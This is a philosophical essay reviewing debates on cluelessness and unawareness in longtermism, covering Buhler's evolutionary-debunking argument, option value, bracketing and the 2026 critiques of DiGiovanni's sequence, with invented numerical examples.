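People who reject indeterminate credences can say that they have used their best judgment. In March 2025, Buhler asked why we should trust that judgment.

Buhler starts from the claim that beliefs about which actions improve the far future rest on judgment calls, which are intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. He then claims that evolution never selected, even indirectly, against people who make such calls badly. He concludes that we should have no opinion on which actions longtermism recommends.

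The claim about judgment calls is hard to deny. To decide whether reducing existential risk is good, Buhler says, we have to consider which animals matter morally, when humanity will stop farming them, whether we will spread wildlife to other planets, whether digital minds can feel, how likely malevolent actors are to cause astronomical suffering, and what happens if civilizations fight or trade. Then we have to weigh all of this together. Two equally intelligent people with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions.

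OscarD thought some interventions might be more likely to do good, such as teaching very altruistic people about longtermism or making powerful people more altruistic. Buhler asked him to imagine Alice, who is as well informed as OscarD but thinks that teaching altruists about longtermism is slightly bad. If the two agree on all the relevant factors and still disagree about whether the teaching is good, they must be making different judgment calls.

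But judgment calls aren't always unreliable. OscarD pointed out that well-informed people disagreed about who would win the 2024 US presidential election. Buhler agreed that those forecasts also involved judgment calls, but said good forecasters' track records show that their intuitions are somewhat reliable. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about evolution.

To the objection that good judgment about the far future might be a by-product of traits that helped our ancestors survive, Buhler replies that this would be a lucky coincidence. He also denies that his claim about evolution is a questionable judgment call, because assessing it takes only basic logic and an understanding of evolution. This reasoning is too hasty, because our ancestors needed to weigh conflicting evidence about many things, and we can't determine from logic and evolutionary theory alone how far that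 general ability extends.

Michael St. Jules pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow without further premises. One is that nothing except evolution could have made our judgment calls reliable. Another is that a belief is warranted only if something has pushed our judgments towards the truth. Some philosophers deny this second premise and hold that if something seems true to us, that alone can give us some justification for believing it. Buhler agreed that he had assumed both and added a note to the post saying so.

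### 53% against 45%

OscarD also asked why distrust of judgment calls should leave anyone at 50% confidence. Buhler replied with an example in which OscarD is 53% confident that making altruists more longtermist does more good than harm, and Alice is 45% confident. Unless there is reason to think that either of them judges such things well, Buhler would trust them no more than "a dart-throwing chimp".

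OscarD replied that, given these numbers, he would still have a reason to promote longtermism, and Alice would have a reason to stop him or bargain with him. Cluelessness would leave them without guidance only if both were wrong to have such precise credences and should suspend judgment instead.

Pooling their views doesn't settle whether to promote longtermism. A simple average is 49%, which counts slightly against it, but giving OscarD's opinion twice the weight of Alice's raises the average to 50.3%, which counts slightly in favour. The size of the effects matters too. Even at 53%, the action is bad in expectation if the harm when it goes wrong is more than about 13% greater than the benefit when it goes right. Someone who insists on precise credences can choose weights and effect sizes and act on the result, but they can't defend those choices, and small changes to them would reverse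 the result. In a case this close, suspending judgment describes their position better.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Evolution didn't select for correct beliefs about quantum mechanics either, since they didn't help our ancestors survive, yet we don't suspend judgment about it. Physicists can test their theories and learn to distrust the kinds of hunches that keep failing. Experience can therefore make judgments reliable where evolution did not, a possibility St. Jules said Buhler had left out.

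The far future provides no such feedback, since nobody will ever find out whether an action taken in 2025 raised or lowered total welfare across all of time. This answers the objection about physics, but it changes the argument, which now depends on the claim that neither evolution nor experience has corrected our judgments about the far future. It depends mainly on the lack of experience. A longtermist could still say that skill at short-term forecasting carries over. Buhler thinks longtermists assume this without justification, and nobody can check it for the longest time spans.

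Philosophy is a harder case because it gets little feedback. Chappell says that starting a nuclear war is clearly bad in expectation. The commenter on his essay imagined an "Anti-Richard" who judges the opposite, perhaps because the survivors might build a more resilient civilization, and asked why anyone should trust Richard more. The commenter said we can trust people who say that jumping off a cliff is deadly, because evolution removed those who thought otherwise. Chappell replied that one could ask the same question about any philosophical belief, including the belief that the past is a guide to the future, and that we can only look at the claims and judge which is more credible.

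Chappell is right that the demand is very strong. The principle that we shouldn't trust a judgment call without independent evidence that it is reliable is itself a philosophical judgment that no experience has tested. Judgments about the far future are still more doubtful than most philosophical beliefs, because they also depend on a long series of empirical guesses. But that is a difference of degree, and OscarD had already objected that no clear line separates evidence from judgment calls.

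Buhler now accepts a version of this. His story *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) allows that some contrived choices are easy, such as whether to press a button that would certainly rid the universe of unwanted suffering and change nothing else. As the choices become more realistic, preferences stop being justified and become arbitrary at some point, but Buhler doesn't claim to know where.

### Is optimism about humanity suspect?

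Buhler's other March 2025 argument, in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, challenges the judgment calls behind optimistic longtermism, the view that we can and should improve the far future by reducing existential risk and making humanity's future bigger. Buhler suggests that evolution may have favoured this optimism whether or not it is true, because people who felt hopeful about humanity's future had more children, all else equal.

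A commenter, Cody, replied that such stories are easy to invent. Pessimism could have helped our ancestors notice dangers, and evolution more plausibly favoured a desire to have sex and look after children than any view about the distant future. Many people also feel that creating happy lives is morally neutral, which would be surprising if evolution had strongly favoured the opposite view. Cody wanted evidence from evolutionary psychology that the trait is heritable and that selection best explains it.

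Buhler replied that the selection effect is trivially real and that only its strength is in question. Cody's objection is stronger than Buhler acknowledges, because selection can't act on a trait that isn't heritable, and Buhler offers no evidence that this one is. Buhler also said that only people with views about the far future are relevant, and that "save humanity" is surely a more adaptive belief than its opposite. These points make the bias plausible but don't show that it exists.

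Chappell objected that evolutionary pressure towards a belief isn't a problem if the belief is true, as with the belief that pain is bad. But if we would hold a belief whether or not it was true, holding it is no evidence that it is true. Suppose people would feel optimistic in 90% of cases where humanity's survival is good and in 30% of cases where it is bad. The feeling is then three times as likely if optimism is correct, so it is some evidence for optimism. If evolution raises the 30% to 90%, the feeling is equally likely either way and is no longer evidence.

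Losing this evidence would only return us to whatever we ought to believe without it. Buhler says the argument doesn't support pessimistic longtermism, the view that a smaller future or none would be better. It also doesn't weaken any case for optimism that rests on something other than the feeling, though he doubts that such a case can avoid judgment calls. He doesn't expect the argument to persuade many optimists, and thinks that showing them important considerations they had missed may work better, so that they wonder what else they are missing.

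## Unknown consequences and whether longtermism can guide action

Buhler's October 2025 essay *Discussions of Longtermism should focus on the problem of Unawareness* is about possible consequences that have never occurred to us, or that we grasp only vaguely. Buhler thinks the debates about longtermism's other problems, such as whether to discount the interests of future people, are nearly exhausted, and that unawareness is the deepest remaining challenge.

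The philosopher Joe Roussos had presented the problem to longtermists in 2021, and DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, had argued that it prevents us from comparing strategies by their overall value. In *A list of resources on Cluelessness*, Buhler (2025) calls the sequence containing that post the best and most comprehensive resource on the topic. While DiGiovanni mostly examined particular ways of reducing existential risk, Buhler asks whether reducing it is good at all and extends the doubt to other longtermist work.

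### Lola's donation

Lola is deciding whether to donate to a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. As a longtermist, she has to consider more than the donation's long-run effects on the climate. It might also change the chance of an existential catastrophe by affecting wars over resources, the resilience of ecosystems and which technologies become locked in, and nobody has traced most of these causal chains.

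Lola is unaware of some possible outcomes of her options, and taking them into account would change which option is better. Buhler calls this determinative unawareness. Someone choosing a present for a friend is unaware of nearly as much, but isn't trying to do what is best for everyone for all time, so the unknown outcomes don't matter to the choice.

Buhler's formal definition requires only that some such outcomes exist. This is too weak, because one unknown outcome could reverse the ranking and another could reverse it back. His argument needs the stronger claim that the unknown outcomes, taken together, might outweigh the known ones in either direction. He also denies that they cancel out. New technologies may have done more unforeseen harm than unforeseen good, which counts against the donation. But people may notice reasons for inaction more readily than reasons for action, which suggests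 that the reasons they have missed favour acting.

### Putting a value on the unknown

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and William MacAskill compare unawareness with ordinary uncertainty. A person who doesn't know which outcome will occur might also choose differently with more information, but we don't call her irrational for acting on the information she has. Buhler thinks the comparison works only if the unknown outcomes are too small to matter or if Lola can estimate their value.

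Greaves and MacAskill suggest that she can, by putting everything she hasn't thought of into a single "catchall" state and giving it a probability and a value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outcomes she knows about are worth +10 on average and that the catchall has a probability of one half. If the catchall's value is between −5 and +5, the donation is worth between 2.5 and 7.5, and she should make it. If its value is between −100 and +100, the donation is worth between −45 and +55, which doesn't settle whether she should make it. Greaves and MacAskill don't explain how to choose the catchall's value.

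Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed estimating unforeseen consequences from how similar decisions turned out. Buhler doubts that longtermists have any similar decisions to learn from. Benjamin Franklin's bequests served Boston and Philadelphia long after his death, and some climate models from the 1980s closely matched later temperatures, but having a lasting effect or predicting one quantity is much easier than making the whole future better. Tomasik suggested a closer parallel, in which an altruist in 1800 might rightly have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection and wisdom were worth promoting, so perhaps they still are. Buhler replies that even if promoting them has done good so far, nobody knows whether it will have done good by the end of time. DiGiovanni adds that civilization's stability also helped factory farming grow.

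We know more than the altruist of 1800 did, but Buhler compares our advantage to that of a swimmer who sets out for Greenland from the tip of Argentina instead of Antarctica.

His more formal version of this point uses what the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield calls insensitivity to mild sweetening. For example, if an act's net value lies anywhere from −100 to +80, evidence worth +5 moves the range to −95 to +85, and the act could still be good or bad.

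Stronger evidence could settle the question by shifting the range by more than 100 or by making it much narrower. Whether evidence is strong enough to do this depends on how wide the range is to begin with, and Buhler never derives a range. He concedes that he can't show that no evidence is strong enough, but says that longtermists have to show that some is.

### Leaving it to our descendants

According to the option value argument, we should keep humanity alive even if we distrust our own judgment about whether its survival is good. Our descendants will be better placed to judge, and they can act on their answer.

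Buhler thinks this requires three assumptions. Our descendants must be more confident about the answer than we are, and they must be right. The good of leaving them a future worth keeping must also outweigh the harm of leaving them one they should have been spared, after allowing for their power to end it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of survival depends on that power. Suppose good and bad futures are equally likely, a good one is worth +10, and a bad one is worth −14, or only −2 if our descendants stop it early. If r is the chance that they would stop a bad future, the expected value of survival is −2 + 6r, which is positive only if r is above one third. The upside-focused colonist curse is a reason to think r is low, because agents who don't mind suffering would tend to control the futures with the most of it. In a passage that appears in *The option value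 argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Lukas Gloor allows that option value counts for something but thinks people greatly exaggerate it.

In January 2026, a commenter called 12345 defended the argument, saying that work on existential risk needs no estimate of all effects until the end of time. They said it only has to make extinction less likely, because only survival preserves humanity's ability to solve problems and correct its mistakes. They also thought that civilization would collapse if everybody adopted cluelessness, and that preserving options was a principled way out of the paralysis.

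Buhler answered that this is still a claim about total welfare, because keeping options open helps only if people eventually use them to make things better overall. The alternative is to value the existence of agents from Earth for its own sake, whatever they do to others, which requires explaining why that isn't arbitrary. This seems right. Buhler also said that researchers already consider the option value argument bad, which is odd because his October essay cites about a dozen works that defend preserving options.

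The case for an intervention depends on whether its goal is good and whether it achieves that goal. DiGiovanni, drawing on unpublished work by Anni Leskelä, calls these requirements outcome robustness and implementation robustness, and Buhler thinks work on existential risk may fail both. Campaigns against wildfires have sometimes caused bigger fires by preventing small ones, and he thinks people who try to reduce long-term risks badly underrate such effects. A safeguard that prevents a minor AI accident might also prevent the alarm that would have averted a major one. These examples show that an intervention can backfire, but showing that we can't tell whether it probably will requires a further argument.

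### AI, s-risks and the 2023 advice

Some longtermists accept that survival might be bad and work on preventing terrible futures instead. Buhler thinks the doubt applies to their work too, because anything that changes which future gets locked in surely also changes the chance of extinction. To use invented numbers again, suppose a project prevents suffering worth 10 units and alters humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000. If the value of survival lies anywhere between −10 million and +10 million units, that side effect is worth anything from −100 to +100, so even a tiny change in the chance of survival can outweigh the intended benefit.

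The same reasoning undermines Buhler's advice from 2023. He recommended safeguards against near misses, but a safeguard that makes powerful AI less likely to cause suffering might also lead people to build it sooner, with unknown effects on who ends up controlling space. Caring only about suffering doesn't remove the difficulty, because aliens who replaced us might cause more of it than we would. Work on AI alignment has the same problem. In the earlier example, preventing a misaligned AI from taking over was worth three times as much as preventing another kind of extinction, but if nobody knows whether humanity's future is good, it could equally be three times as bad.

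The curse itself may still be real, but Buhler no longer claims to know how much it counts for once everything else is weighed.

This has affected at least one person's choice of work. A commenter on *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* who works on animal welfare would have been much more likely to go into AI safety, with a focus on s-risks, without DiGiovanni's sequence.

### What would be strong enough

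Buhler thinks a newly discovered selection effect could overcome unawareness. For example, we might learn that civilizations that would do more harm than good tend to die out before they industrialize. Since ours has industrialized, we could then conclude that it would probably do more good than harm, without listing everything it might do.

Suppose that half of the good civilizations get through and only 1% of the harmful ones do. Someone whose credence that our civilization is good ranges from 10% to 90% should then have a credence between about 85% and 99.8% that it is good if it gets through. Evidence like this narrows the range, which mild sweetening can't do. The narrowing might still not be enough, since with a credence of 85%, survival would be bad in expectation if harmful futures were more than about six times as bad as good ones are good.

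Buhler stresses that the example is hypothetical. We have observed only one industrial civilization, so support for such an effect would have to come mostly from theory, as it does for the grabby values selection thesis. The closest proposal in the debate over his 2023 posts is Deutsch's claim that only tolerant, truth-seeking societies can keep expanding. Even if that were established, we would still need to find an intervention that reliably helps such a society survive.

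### Acting without an answer

Longtermists usually combine impartial consequentialism, which judges acts by their total consequences for everyone, with the rule that we should maximize expected value. Buhler thinks unawareness makes it impossible to follow both, so anyone who wants guidance has to relax one of them.

Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé propose replacing the expected value rule with bracketing, in which we set aside the consequences we are clueless about and compare acts by the rest. But it is hard to decide what counts as one consequence. Suppose a donation is worth 5 to one group, u to a second and −10 − u to a third, where u could be anything from −100 to +100. If we take the groups separately, only the first effect has a clear sign, and it favours donating. But the three effects add up to −5 whatever u is, which counts against donating.

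Relying on the largest collection of effects whose total has a clear sign can give conflicting answers. If we add a fourth group, for whom the donation is worth 10 − u, the total for all four groups is 5 − u, which could be good or bad. The first three groups still total −5, while the first, second and fourth total +15, and these two collections are equally large. DiGiovanni thinks the best-motivated way of dividing up consequences leads to conflicts like this.

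Bracketing may not save longtermism even where it works. Clifton points out that people who bracket out exotic effects but keep ordinary long-term ones need to explain why they don't bracket out both.

Others relax impartiality. Magnus Vinding has suggested relying on virtues, or giving extra weight to consequences within a limited scope. Buhler objects that impartiality was attractive because it ruled out arbitrarily favouring some beings, and that even over a shorter horizon, unknown consequences can determine which action is best.

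DiGiovanni's metanormative bracketing applies the idea to whole moral views. If impartial consequentialism can't determine whether we should help an animal in pain, but an ethic of compassion can, we follow the ethic of compassion. Buhler finds this appealing but untested. Ameenah, in an entry for EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), objects that the method needs a rule for dividing up moral views, and that adding one undermines the case for focusing on the near term.

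Buhler also thinks it defensible to give up longtermism. The effort could go to people we know how to help, such as the millions who suffer from cluster headaches. This counts against the argument that we should ignore unawareness because we lose nothing if longtermism is hopeless anyway.

Buhler's own practice is close to bracketing. He told 12345 that he has no idea whether relieving the agony of animals today is good once all indirect effects count, but that he finds doing it far more justifiable than reducing existential risk and letting future people decide what to do. In his work on the Cross-Cause Fund, he expects the team to assign a tentative value of 0 to any effect whose plausible range includes both good and bad values. A project with a known benefit of 5 and unknown effects between −100 and +80 would then count as +5. In a spreadsheet, this works the same way as the cancelling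 out he rejects, but he doesn't infer that the project is good overall.

Vasco Grilo, who worries about how such projects affect soil invertebrates, objected that many donors also care about not causing harm, and that an unknown effect can matter a lot to them. Buhler tentatively agreed that this was the strongest argument against using zeros, but said it would count against donating to almost anything.

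### The critics of 2026

The August 2026 event was about DiGiovanni's sequence. He concludes that total consequences never justify preferring one action to another, whereas Buhler allows that evidence could justify such a preference. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that there were 76 entries and that three judges had not significantly changed their minds. Two of the judges, Clifton and DiGiovanni, co-wrote the paper on bracketing, so their unchanged views are weak evidence that the critics failed. Buhler was shortlisted and won a prize for his comments.

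Grilo defended precise comparisons in Tremlett's discussion thread, *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Grilo would always guess whether one object's expected mass is smaller than, equal to or larger than another's, and took the same view of welfare. Grilo also argued that two worlds must be comparable if they differ only by a minute movement of one electron, and that a long chain of such steps connects any two worlds. But this doesn't prove that any two worlds are comparable. If A is better than B and C is better than B, we still don't know how A compares with C.

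Grilo's examples are harder to dismiss. One was a choice between torturing one's family and friends and giving $100 to the Shrimp Welfare Project. DiGiovanni agrees that we should prefer the donation, but not because of its total consequences. Buhler can say the same, since he thinks other moral reasons still apply. That answer wouldn't help him defend AI safety work, though, because the usual case for that work depends on its consequences.

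Another commenter, Matt Wahl, compared giving 10% of his income to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, with taking a nice holiday. He could think of ways the gift might do more harm, but found none likely enough to matter. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, Buhler suggested that the recipients might eat more farmed animals, or that a slightly larger population might speed up progress and so raise the risk from AI. Wahl said that no credence he considered reasonable made these likely enough to change the comparison, a position Buhler found hardly defensible. They disagree about how wide the range of reasonable credences is, and neither has a way to measure it.

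K. Kirdan asked why we should be clueless even about the value of learning, which is useful for almost any goal. DiGiovanni had warned that reflection might lead someone to a worse project than they would have chosen otherwise. Kirdan granted that learning can go wrong and has drawbacks, but saw no reason why it should be so much riskier for impartial altruists than for everyone else. In his essay, Buhler responds to a different proposal, that we equip our descendants to do better. He argues that if we can't tell whether their existence is good, we can't tell whether empowering them is good either. This argument is weaker against one person studying the problem. Buhler calls for more research on unawareness, though his view doesn't let him justify it by its total consequences.

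In his winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise credences and argues that they still rule out some actions. Suppose we have two reasonable sets of credences. Option A is worth +10 on the first and −10 on the second, B is worth −10 and +10, and C is worth −1 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both sets. But tossing a coin between A and B is worth 0 on both, so we should prefer the coin toss to C. Thornley thinks this kind of reasoning probably eliminates almost all actions, including giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation.

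Clifton admired the argument but thought that being best on one reasonable set of credences was a weak reason to take an action that might be terrible on another. His example was staying at a relatively responsible AI lab when, on different credences, it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. If Thornley is right, Buhler can't say that impartial consequentialism gives no guidance at all. But working to reduce existential risk and working against it could be like A and B, each best on some reasonable credences, and we couldn't use Thornley's method to choose between them.
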